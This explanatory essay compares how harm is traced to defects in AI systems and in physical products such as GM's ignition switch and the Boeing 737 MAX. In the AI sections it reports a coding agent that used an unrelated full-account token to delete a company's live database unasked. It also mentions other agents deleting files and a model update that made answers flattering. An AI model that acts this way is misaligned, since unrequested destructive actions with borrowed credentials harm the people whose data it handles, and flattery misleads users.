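# Tracing harm to flaws in AI models and to defects in physical products

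## What tracing a harm to a defect requires

When a product injures someone, engineers and courts try to trace the harm to a defect, meaning a property of the product that makes it less safe than the law or its own specification requires. The practice developed around machines. A car has drawings, part numbers and service records, and a wreck usually leaves something to examine. Companies now also sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, give advice and operate other software, and some of these cause harm too. Hoffmann (2025) reported in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public collection, contained more than 1,200 harms and near misses. Someone investigating one of these incidents faces the same questions as a crash investigator but usually has less to measure.

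There are five such questions, and they come in roughly this order:

1. What happened? Skid marks, recorded speeds or a log of commands fix the sequence of events.
2. Which element failed? It may be a part, an instruction or a person's action, and finding it means ruling out the others.
3. Why did it fail? A brake hose may burst from age, from a bad batch of rubber, or because a drawing routed it against the exhaust.
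4. Which other units share the fault? The answer defines the recall population, the set of units that a maker or regulator judges defective and calls back for repair.
5. Who knew, and when? Engineering cannot settle this, but emails and meeting notes sometimes can. Fraud law turns on it, because fraud requires scienter: knowledge that a statement is false or, in many settings, recklessness about its truth.

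### Kinds of cause and kinds of defect

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. For example, a driver's texting is a but-for cause of a crash if the car would otherwise have stopped in time. Every accident has many but-for causes. The root cause is the earliest factor in the causal chain whose correction would prevent the failure from recurring. If a hose burst because the drawing routed it against the exhaust, a new hose will eventually burst too, so the maker has to change the drawing. This definition is less precise than the word "earliest" suggests. An investigator has to choose where to stop, because the chain also includes the person who approved the drawing and the person who set the deadline for approving it.

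Courts in injury cases split the causal question another way, into general and specific causation. General causation is whether a product can cause this kind of harm, such as whether a leaking exhaust can poison people in a car's cabin. Specific causation is whether the product caused this person's harm, such as whether the driver was poisoned by the leak or by a faulty boiler at home. Where a harm has several common causes, experts may be able to offer only a probability of causation, which is an estimate of the chance that the product caused the person's harm.

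The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of US product law on which many courts draw, has three categories of defect: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design, as when a single car leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc. The maker's care is no defence, because the unit is defective "even though all possible care was exercised", according to the rule as reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it, as when each car of a model has a fuel tank that ruptures in a slow rear-end collision.

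The two kinds of defect need different proof. An examiner can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the product, such as a cracked disc, with its design drawing. When the parties dispute the design itself, the court needs another standard, and US courts use two. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. The risk-utility test weighs the danger against the product's usefulness and the cost of a safer design. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half of the US states have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test in favour of risk-utility.

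To hold a seller liable for a defect, the claimant must connect it to the harm. Harm alone does not prove that a product was defective. Open Casebook, a teaching text, gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bike shop in a car that, as far as anyone could tell, was working properly.

### The layers of a deployed AI system

Most of the AI systems that now cause disputes run on language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers incidents with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running other software. It sorts the causes into system factors, which stay the same from use to use, contextual factors, which vary with the job, and cognitive errors, which are the agent's own slips in observing, understanding or acting. Cognitive errors arise from the other two and are the last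 step before the harm. The system and its context can be divided further into seven layers, which different people control.

| Layer | What it is | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and rewards | The text a model learns from, and the scores that reinforce some outputs over others | The developer, though users' ratings can feed into the scores |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces; they fix the model's dispositions, its tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations | The developer, or anyone who modifies a copy of a model with public weights |
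| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's words | The operator; users sometimes add rules of their own |
| Scaffold | The software that feeds the model text, runs its tools and passes on its output | The operator or its supplier |
| Tools | Programs, accounts and passwords within the model's reach | The tool's provider decides what it can do; the operator or user grants access |
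| User input | The request, with any files or web pages that come along | The user, and outsiders who plant text where the system will read it |
| Random sampling | The chance draw that selects each fragment of text | The developer or operator sets how much chance there is; nobody chooses the draw |

Hoffmann illustrates the roles with a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds on its model GPT-5 for an insurance company. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the operator (Hoffmann's word is "deployer"), and the insurer's customers are the users. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and operator. Hoffmann adds that outsiders generally cannot tell which model is inside a system that did harm. Tracing the harm can therefore stall at the second of the five questions, before anyone has examined a model.

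Even a developer with full access may not make much progress on the first layer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company could not identify a single cause. It suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery in combination.

### One deletion, many causes

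On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab gives an account for Railway, the firm that hosted the data, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

They agree on the main steps. The agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a programming tool that supplied the scaffold. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine job in PocketOS's test environment when a login credential did not match. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file on the machine. It used the token to send Railway one command that erased a storage volume holding the customers' live data. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine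 seconds.

Now change one layer at a time and leave the rest alone.

The evidence of a defect is strongest for the tools. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it carried authority over the whole account. The delete command would have failed with a token limited to domains. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists some, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's website also delayed every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel it, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to both. If that delay had been in place in April, Crane could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon.

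The scaffold is another place to intervene. If Cursor had held the command for approval, a person could have refused it. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes such guardrails, but they did not stop this command.

Whether the system prompt was defective is less clear. The agent later quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent did not use it for the deletion, so the rule, read literally, did not apply. A rule that named storage volumes might have prevented the deletion. Crane doubts that any wording is enough, arguing that a prompt is only advice to a model and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the host's servers.

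A different user input might also have saved the data, such as an instruction to stop and ask whenever a login fails. Different training might have saved it too, if it had made the model more likely to ask before deleting anything. The same model, given the same text, might also have asked on another random draw. How often it would have asked is unknown. Rerunning the session many times from the point where the credential failed would give an estimate, but neither account reports doing this.

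So the harm has several but-for causes. The token and the missing delay are almost certainly among them, because a more limited token or a delay would have blocked the command whatever the model produced. The prompt and the training plausibly are too, but that is a guess. Which cause to call the root cause depends on which failure one wants to prevent. Railway's fix protects its customers from instant deletion, but not people whose files are stored elsewhere.

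Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off the question of the model's share. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that the internet largely blamed Crane. Crane also put weight on what he called the agent's written confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. The confession is poor evidence of cause, because a model asked to explain a deletion will generate an explanation that fits the record in front of it, whether or not anything like that explanation produced the act. The agent's statement that it had "guessed" the command would affect only test data is therefore a hypothesis to be tested.

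Railway later recovered the database, after Crane had published his account and restored a three-month-old copy. The analysis should therefore include backups, although they are not part of the AI system. In September 2026 TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relayed a developer's since-deleted post saying that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had removed 48,218 files. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent had treated links to other folders as ordinary folders and followed them into live work. There was no remote backup, and the file history could not be recovered. In November Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that a Claude agent had deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of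 Chicago, who recovered them through Dropbox. These three stories about Claude models do not prove a disposition in the models, since nobody has counted the similar jobs that ended well, and the confusion about links in the September case had no part in the PocketOS deletion.

### A worn tyre, a wet road and a fast driver

Physical accidents can also lack a single cause. In February 2020 a bus with 20 passengers left a motorway in the rain at Pala Mesa, California, and rolled over, killing three of them. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Bus Roadway Departure and Rollover* (2022) attributes the loss of control to a combination of worn rear tyres, too much speed for the conditions, and the driver's braking and steering. The Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, could not determine whether the bus would have lost control without the driver's braking and steering.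 Deeper tread, a lower speed or releasing the brake might each have kept the bus on the road. So might electronic stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to correct a skid, which the law did not require when the bus was built.

What the investigators did have was numbers, and in most cases something to hold them against.

| Factor | What investigators found | Standard for comparison |
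| --- | --- | --- |
| Bus: inner rear tyres | 1/32 inch of tread | Legal minimum of 2/32 inch |
| Bus: speed | 73–75 mph, from the engine's data recorder | Posted limit of 70 mph |
| Bus: road friction just before the first tyre mark | 0.36–0.37 | California's threshold of 0.30 for new road surfaces |
| Bus: braking | 7 seconds without a break | State handbook: stop braking in a skid |
| PocketOS: reach of the token | The whole account | The job of managing web domains |
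| PocketOS: delay before deletion | None | 48 hours on the host's own website |
| PocketOS: model's disposition to delete without asking | Rate unknown | No agreed maximum |

Drivers behind the bus thought it was keeping pace with traffic at about 60–65 mph, but the data recorder put its speed about ten miles an hour higher. Friction tests made a slippery surface an unlikely explanation. Tread measurements contradicted the operating company's inspection form, on which someone had marked the tyres "OK" 12 days earlier. But no regulation gives a safe speed for those tyres in that rain, so the finding that the bus was going "too fast for the conditions" is a judgement based on the NTSB's reasoning about grip.

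The token and the missing delay can be compared with a standard about as easily as the tyres can. Ordinary software is easy to inspect. The table's last row is the difficult case, because nobody can measure a disposition directly from a model's weights, and a developer's description of how the model should behave seldom specifies how often it may fail.

Records of AI incidents are also thinner. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting. They also note that a draft European code called for root cause analysis without describing how to do it. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting AI incidents, and no widely adopted system for collecting near misses like those in other high-risk industries.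 Fuller logs would help, but they contain what users typed, which raises a privacy problem that tyre measurements do not.

### Why a model flaw resembles a design defect

An inspector who finds bald tyres on one bus learns little about the other buses in the fleet, because each tyre wears separately. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file, and every faithful copy holds the same numbers. Two companies that run the same version therefore have models with the same dispositions. Given identical text and settings, both copies assign the same probabilities to what comes next. The companies will still see different behaviour, because their prompts, tools and random draws differ.

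Suppose that in a particular setup a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting data after a login fails. Every copy has the same chance in that setup, so a million sessions with a failed login would produce about a thousand deletions. An investigator who compared the copies that deleted data with those that did not would find no difference between them, which is the pattern of a design defect. A recall would cover every deployment of that version, although the danger varies with what each operator has connected to it. Something closer to a manufacturing defect can occur, for example when a file is corrupted or an operator loads the wrong version, but comparing the files would quickly reveal it.

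A claimant harmed by a model that deletes without asking will probably have to argue as one would about a fuel tank, by showing that a safer design was available, whether in the training or in a scaffold that asks for confirmation. The claimant could instead allege a manufacturing defect, which the Restatement defines as a departure from the *intended* design. A developer that trains a model to ask before deleting surely did not intend one that deletes unasked, so the whole product line would count as a manufacturing error. That departure is hard to show, however, because the developer's intention exists as prose and training targets rather than an engineering drawing, and there is no correctly made unit to compare with the faulty ones.

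Shared weights also make accidents harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count harm from one model across many separate deployments as one incident or many.

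## How General Motors' ignition switch fault was traced to one small part

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began to recall small cars whose ignition keys could slip out of position while the car was moving. A plunger and a spring inside the ignition switch held the key too weakly. The Saturn Ion had used the switch since 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt since 2004. Although the fault was simple, GM's investigators took years to find it, and an engineer working for the family of a driver who had died made the decisive comparison.

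### From a loose key to a disabled airbag

Inside the switch, a spring presses a plunger into a notch, which holds the key in the "run" position. To turn the key, the driver has to force the plunger out of the notch. Engineers measure this resistance as torque, in newton centimetres (N-cm). GM specified 20 N-cm, plus or minus 5, so the minimum was 15 N-cm, about the turning effect of a 1.5 kg weight hung one centimetre from the pivot.

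The Justice Department's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes a statement of facts that GM accepted as accurate. By that account, the failure runs as follows:

1. The switch resists with less torque than GM's minimum.
2. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring turns the key from "run" to "accessory" or "off".
3. The engine stops, and the driver loses power steering and power brakes.
4. The electronic module that fires the airbags loses power too.
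5. If the car then crashes, the front airbags may not inflate.

An ordinary set of keys is too light to turn even a weak ignition switch while the car is standing still, but GM's engineers calculated that a pothole could make the keys pull hard enough. Their figures appear in slides prepared for the recall decision, *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch*. Turning a 10 N-cm switch would take about 1.8 to 2.1 pounds on the key ring, depending on the position of the steering column. Turning a 15 N-cm switch, the specified minimum, would take 2.7 to 3.1 pounds. The keys and fobs that the engineers weighed came to 0.2 pounds. In a test, a pothole at 25 mph had jolted a car with 13.1 times the force of gravity, which would make the same keys pull with a force of 2.66 pounds. That is enough to turn the 10 N-cm switch but slightly too little to turn the 15 N-cm one. The calculation is rough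 because it uses a measurement from a Cadillac rather than a Cobalt and treats a momentary peak as a steady load.

As with the PocketOS deletion, GM could have intervened at several points. The Cobalt's key had a slot for the key ring, and a round hole would have given the ring less leverage. GM rejected that change in 2005, although it would have cost less than a dollar a car. GM could also have designed the airbag module to stay on briefly after the key left "run". Cramped seating is a poor explanation, since the Cobalt had 91 mm between the driver's leg and the key cylinder, compared with 56 mm in the Buick LaCrosse, according to GM's slides.

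The switch did not necessarily cause the crashes. In every report of a failed airbag that GM reviewed, the car had left the road, often hitting small objects before the main impact. The key may sometimes have turned only then, after the driver had lost control. In such a case, if the airbag would have prevented the injury, the switch would be a but-for cause of the injury but not of the crash.

### Two switches side by side

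In March 2010 Brooke Melton, aged 29, died when her 2005 Cobalt crashed in Georgia. Her family sued, alleging that she had lost control because the power steering failed. The car's data module had recorded the key position as "accessory". The family's lawyers hired Mark Hood, an engineer at McSwain Engineering, who X-rayed Cobalt switches, took them apart and measured them.

Hood compared a switch from the 2005 model year with a new replacement part bought for the same car. The older switch had a plunger 1.6 mm shorter and took about half as much torque to turn. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014) includes an earlier measurement that Delphi, the switch's supplier, reported to GM before production began.

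| Switch | Plunger length | Torque from "run" to "accessory" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GM's specification | – | 20 N-cm, minimum 15 |
| Pre-production switch, February 2002 | – | As low as 9.5 N-cm |
| 2005 Cobalt | 10.6 mm | 9.24 N-cm |
| New replacement part | 12.2 mm | 17.57 N-cm |

Although Hood compared a used part with an unused one, wear cannot explain why one plunger was longer overall and had a different spring. Wear is also unlikely to explain the difference in torque, because the switch was already that weak when new, according to the 2002 figure.

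Hood also measured how far the plunger stuck out in switches from several cars. It stuck out 3.68 mm in a 2005 Cobalt, 3.95 mm in one built in August 2006, 4.77 mm in one built in March 2007 and 5.08 mm in a 2008 car. The evidence is weak because he measured only one car for each date, but it places the change in the winter of 2006–07 or shortly before.

The comparison worked because the old switches still existed in customers' cars and salvage yards, and because the replacement was nearly the same part. Without GM's torque specification, Hood could have shown that the two switches differed but not that the older one was unacceptable. GM's own lawyers noted that the switch did not meet the specification when they advised the company to settle the Melton case in July 2013. They expected a jury to find the switch unreasonably dangerous, and GM settled for $5 million.

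The switch does not fit neatly into one legal category because it resembles both a manufacturing defect and a design defect. It did not meet its specification, but the factory was building what the responsible engineer had approved, so the whole line had the same weakness. Because the specification set a written minimum, a claimant has a strong argument under either category.

None of this needed new science. Delphi had measured the low torque in February 2002, and GM announced the recall 12 years later.

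### Two switches under one part number

The replacement part was different because GM had changed the switch without telling its own investigators. In 2002 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, had approved the original design although it repeatedly failed torque tests by the supplier, Delphi. Delphi had warned that a fix could damage other components and cause delay. DeGiorgio called the part "the switch from hell" in an email. In April 2006, after many complaints, he approved a version with a longer plunger and a stronger spring but kept the old part number, contrary to GM's accepted practice. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014) puts the cost of the change at 90 cents a part and about $400,000 in tooling.

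Per 100,000 cars per year, GM counted 0.89 reports of failed airbags for 2005 Cobalts, 0.38 for 2006 models and 0.29 for 2007 models. It attributed no failures in later models to the switch. When failures stop, investigators look for something that changed at the same time. GM's parts records listed the switch under the same part number in every model year, so it appeared not to have changed and therefore did not seem to explain why the failures stopped.

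John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability lawyers, came close to finding the cause. He began tracking Cobalt airbag failures in 2007, noticed that they ended with the 2007 model year and wondered whether someone had changed the switch, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*. When asked in 2009, DeGiorgio denied that the switch had been changed. He gave another investigator the same answer in early 2012, and that investigator kept asking for work on possible electrical causes.

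GM had other ways to discover the change, so the part number was not the only obstacle. Its internal records included a note from March 2007 that the plunger force "was increased". Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a handful of engineers in other departments had received copies of emails describing the new part. Anyone could also have found the change by opening two switches and comparing them. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), a hearing record, subcommittee chairman Tim Murphy complained that GM had not done this in over seven years of investigation.

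In spring 2012, GM staff visiting a salvage yard to look for electrical faults noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. One of them got hand-held scales for weighing fish from a bait shop, and the group used them to measure the force needed to turn the key. On 22 May a team returned with proper instruments and examined 44 cars. Most of those from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below the torque specification, and cars built from some point in 2006 onwards met it. GM's statistical test confirmed a difference between the earlier and later switches, but its estimate of the difference was imprecise, ranging from 0.9 to 10.7 N-cm.

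So the unchanged part number can explain much of the delay before May 2012 but not the 20 months that followed. Even after Delphi confirmed the redesign in October 2013, a slide in *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment*, an earlier version of GM's recall presentation, listed the switch's mechanical characteristics as unchanged for all model years, then described the change on the next line.

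### Committees, silos and denials

In 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor at the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and found that the engineers who studied the stalling cars in 2004 and 2005 did not know that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. Other GM employees had understood the connection by 2001.

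Because of that gap in knowledge, engineers classed the stalls as an inconvenience, reasoning that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. Any fix therefore had to justify its cost. GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004 and closed it four months later because no fix offered "an acceptable business case". At least one manager disagreed, arguing that the sudden loss of power steering and power brakes was dangerous in itself and that cost should not matter. Instead of changing the switch, GM told dealers to advise customers to take unneeded items off their key rings. It later offered an insert that turned the key's slot into a hole, and about 430 customers received one.

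*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes two committees that considered the problem in March 2005. GM had staffed one of them with engineers from different vehicle systems so that somebody would notice if a fault in one system affected another. A presentation to that committee listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas's complaint that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees", and says he struggled to identify anyone on them who had made a decision. Employees used the term "GM nod" for when everyone in a meeting agreed on a plan and then nobody carried it out.

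Outsiders explained the airbag failures better than GM's engineers did, despite having less information. Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, examined a Cobalt after an October 2006 crash that killed two teenagers. He found the switch in "accessory", looked up other drivers' complaints and GM's bulletin to dealers, and concluded in February 2007 that the key position had kept the airbags from firing. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion that April. GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switch recalled seeing it before 2014.

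DeGiorgio continued his denials under oath on 29 April 2013. When the Meltons' lawyer showed him X-ray photographs of the old and new plungers, he said he knew of no change that would explain the difference. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference himself. He later acknowledged that he must have ordered the redesign, but maintained that he did not remember doing so. GM waited for an outside expert to repeat the comparison and then for Delphi's paperwork. In June 2013, during that wait, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees with the key in the "accessory" position and the driver's airbag did not inflate.

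In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), given to a Senate subcommittee, Valukas called the story "a series of individual and organizational failures", and Murphy understood his report to have found no cover-up. The report is less reliable as a judgment of GM because GM commissioned it and Valukas's firm later represented the company in its settlement with prosecutors. In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, criticises the investigation for ignoring 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the regulator. The Center also contends that GM had a longer, safer plunger available in 2001 and that Valukas never examined why it chose the short one.

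Confusion alone does not easily explain the conduct that prosecutors later described. In 2005 a senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to dealers to avoid the regulator's attention, although he knew that customers would use it. But the evidence does support Valukas on the airbags in the early years. The engineers who turned down the fixes apparently did not know that people could die because an airbag failed to deploy, though several of their colleagues knew by mid-2012.

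### What the regulator missed

US carmakers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can also open its own investigations. In spring 2007, NHTSA asked GM about the high number of airbag complaints in Cobalts and Ions, but it did not open a formal investigation. Morgan (2015) writes in *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report* that the agency did not document why and stopped monitoring the issue in 2008 when the employee in charge left.

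The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Staff Report on the GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that NHTSA had ample information to identify a potential defect as early as 2007. The agency had Young's report and had commissioned a second investigation of the Wisconsin crash, but it did not explore the link between the switch and the airbags. In June 2015 NHTSA acknowledged that its staff had not understood airbag technology and had failed to challenge what GM told them, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. auto safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015).

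NHTSA also maintained that GM had withheld information. The government audit that Morgan describes did not assess whether GM had disclosed everything, and it is uncertain how much more NHTSA could have achieved with better information. But the trooper had solved the Wisconsin case without GM's internal files.

### Deciding which cars to recall

Once engineers have identified a faulty part, a recall requires a list of the cars that contain it. The part number shows which models use the part. When a maker introduces an improved part under a new number, factory records show the build date at which it replaced the faulty one. The vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code unique to each car, links that date to an individual car, and registration records link the car to its owner.

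The first two steps worked poorly for the ignition switch. The old and new versions had the same part number, so the records did not show when the factory had changed from one to the other. GM's staff estimated that the change happened in early November 2006, while Electronic Design dates it only to some time after 26 June. GM's estimate fitted the data poorly, because four of the five airbag reports for 2007 models came from cars built after the estimated date. The estimate may have been wrong, the factory may have been using up old switches, or those airbags may have failed for another reason. GM considered replacing the switch only in cars built before November 2006 and giving the others a key insert.

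On 7 February 2014 GM recalled about 700,000 Cobalts and closely related Pontiacs, but left out the Ion and three other models with the same switch. Some at GM thought the Ion's layout made it less vulnerable, and its record looked better, with only two possible airbag failures on the slides. But the Ion's data module stopped recording when the module lost power, so it could not show that the key had moved. Two people had died in Ions in 2004 alone after the airbags failed to inflate. After criticism in the press, GM added the missing models on 25 February.

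Spare parts were a further problem, because dealers ordered replacement switches by part number, and the old and new versions shared one. A Cobalt built in 2009 with a good switch could have received a weak one during a repair. GM could not identify such a car from its VIN, which describes the car as it left the factory, and it could not trace every spare switch to the car that received it. In March 2014, GM widened the recall to later cars, up to the 2011 model year, to catch the few that dealers had repaired with old switches. The recall eventually covered 2.59 million cars, according to Bloomberg (2015). Most of the cars added in March probably had sound switches, and many of their owners would not have had to visit a dealer if GM had given the new switch its own part number in 2006.

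Takata's airbag inflators required a different kind of recall. An inflator burns a solid propellant to fill the airbag with gas. Takata, a Japanese supplier to many carmakers, used ammonium nitrate as the propellant, which degrades after years of exposure to moisture and daily temperature swings. Degraded propellant burns too fast, and the pressure can burst the metal housing and throw fragments at the people in the car. An inflator could therefore work properly when new but become dangerous a decade later, and this would happen sooner in Florida's climate than in Minnesota's.

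Build date alone did not show which inflators were dangerous, and the tens of millions in the US were too many to replace at once. NHTSA prioritized the recalls by the age of the car and the climate of the region, starting with older cars in hot, humid places. Some owners received a new inflator of the same kind as a temporary fix and later had to return for a different kind. An engineer can measure an ignition switch to find out whether it is too weak today, but can only estimate the risk that a working inflator will fail, which rises with time.

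### What GM admitted, and how many people died

In September 2015 GM entered into a deferred prosecution agreement on charges of wire fraud and a scheme to conceal facts from a regulator. Prosecutors would drop the charges if GM kept to the agreement's terms for three years. GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. Bloomberg reported that prosecutors charged no individuals.

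GM admitted that it failed to disclose a deadly defect to NHTSA and the public from about spring 2012 until February 2014. The law required disclosure within five working days of identifying a safety defect, and GM missed that deadline by about 20 months. The starting date depends on what particular people knew, which is a separate matter from when the law treats their knowledge as the company's. On 15 May 2012, an electrical engineer told a meeting that included GM's safety director and a senior safety lawyer that the switch was disabling the airbags. A week later, the salvage-yard measurements supported him. GM's staff still kept the problem outside the normal recall process while they worked on a remedy and on answers for the regulator and the press.

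GM presented its recall process to NHTSA as prompt, saying in November 2013 that it reached a recall decision an average of 13 days after a problem formally entered the process. The ignition switch had entered it two days earlier, after some 800 days of investigation, and GM took another 87 days to reach a decision.

Congress had attached no criminal penalty to breaking the five-day reporting rule, so prosecutors relied on more general laws against concealment and fraud. The wire fraud charge concerned used cars that GM had advertised online as "certified", with assurances that the inspection covered the ignition system. About 800 people bought such cars with the weak switch still in place. GM had also never corrected a 2005 statement that the switch was not a safety problem. Prosecutors could also identify a date by which people at GM knew its assurances were false.

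The number of deaths depends on the standard of proof. GM acknowledged 13 in 2014 and 15 by the time of the agreement. The Justice Department's announcement describes those 15 deaths as caused by the switch, but the statement GM signed is worded more cautiously, with the switch described as something that "may have caused or contributed to" the airbags' failure. In June 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general told the Senate that the switch had been linked to more than 110 deaths (Scovel, 2015). IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. The higher figures come from a compensation fund set up by GM, which judged claims individually and did not limit them to the crashes on GM's list.

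The gap between 15 and 124 comes from a dispute about specific causation. Nobody now doubts that the switch can disable an airbag, but proving that it did so in a given crash takes evidence from that crash. GM had 23 reports of failed airbags in Cobalts and a related Pontiac. The cars' data modules recorded the switch position as "accessory" in 13 cases, "run" in eight and "off" in one, and one module held no record. The eight failures in "run" may have had another cause. After a fatal Ion crash in 2004, the driver pleaded guilty to negligent homicide over the death of a passenger whose airbag had not inflated. That car's module could not have recorded whether the key had slipped.

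## How the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were explained and why the fraud case was harder

GM's ignition switch fell short of a written torque specification, so an engineer could prove it faulty by measuring it. The software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes would have passed a similar check, because it behaved as Boeing had specified. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

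Indonesian investigators took a year to explain the first crash. US prosecutors pursued Boeing until May 2025 over what it had told its regulator about MCAS, and obtained a signed admission but no conviction.

### How accident boards get their evidence

An airliner carries two recorders that can survive a crash. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as airspeed, altitude, flap position and how hard the pilots are pulling on the controls. The cockpit voice recorder records speech, radio calls, alarms and background noise, which give clues to what the crew thought was happening. On Flight 610, it recorded a sound like pages turning while the first officer was looking for a checklist.

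Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for using this material. The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and its chief investigator has the right to control the wreckage and see relevant records. The country where the aircraft was designed sends a representative, which helps the investigators get the manufacturer's and regulator's files. Some boards can also compel evidence in their own countries. The NTSB, for example, can subpoena documents and witnesses, a power that outside investigators of AI systems generally lack.

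The main public record of the Lion Air crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. KNKT's investigators searched the seabed for the recorders, visited the Florida workshop that had repaired the faulty sensor, and used an engineering simulator. They also appended an NTSB specialist's report on the aircraft's certification. Ethiopia sent the recorders from its own crash to the French accident bureau, the BEA, whose staff read them under Ethiopian supervision. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, Ethiopia chose Paris to keep the analysis independent of the US manufacturer.

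Accident boards investigate to improve safety, not to assign blame. KNKT warns that its reports "may be misleading if used for any other purpose". One reason for keeping the two separate is that a mechanic who expects to be prosecuted has cause to keep quiet. Annex 13 therefore restricts the release of interviews and cockpit recordings, and US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors have to assemble their own evidence of wrongdoing, whereas a board looks for every factor worth changing, whether or not anyone behaved badly.

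### A false reading and a repeated command

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the angle was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted and the autopilot off. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS could act again about five seconds after the pilots stopped counteracting it.

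On Flight 610, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off run onwards. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude readings, so the captain's displays soon disagreed with the first officer's. As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard warning of a stall.

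MCAS first acted about two minutes later, when the flaps had fully retracted. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but Boeing had not told them in its manuals that the system existed. They retracted the flaps a second time at 06:25:27 local time. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept bringing it back up with the electric trim switch. The first officer was reading out the checklist for unreliable airspeed. That was a reasonable choice given the alerts in front of him, but the instruction to cut power to the trim motor was in the checklist for a runaway stabiliser.

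At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline contains no briefing about how much trim the captain had been applying. The recorder shows how the balance then shifted:

| Local time | Pilot flying | MCAS nose-down command | Pilot's nose-up trim | Trim setting (lower is more nose-down) | Pull on first officer's column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:30:18 | Captain | 6 s | 9 s | 5.5 | – |
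| 06:30:38 | Captain | 5 s | 3 s | 4.8 | – |
| 06:31:00 | First officer | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 | – |
| 06:31:15 | First officer | 3 s | 5 s | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27 | First officer | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
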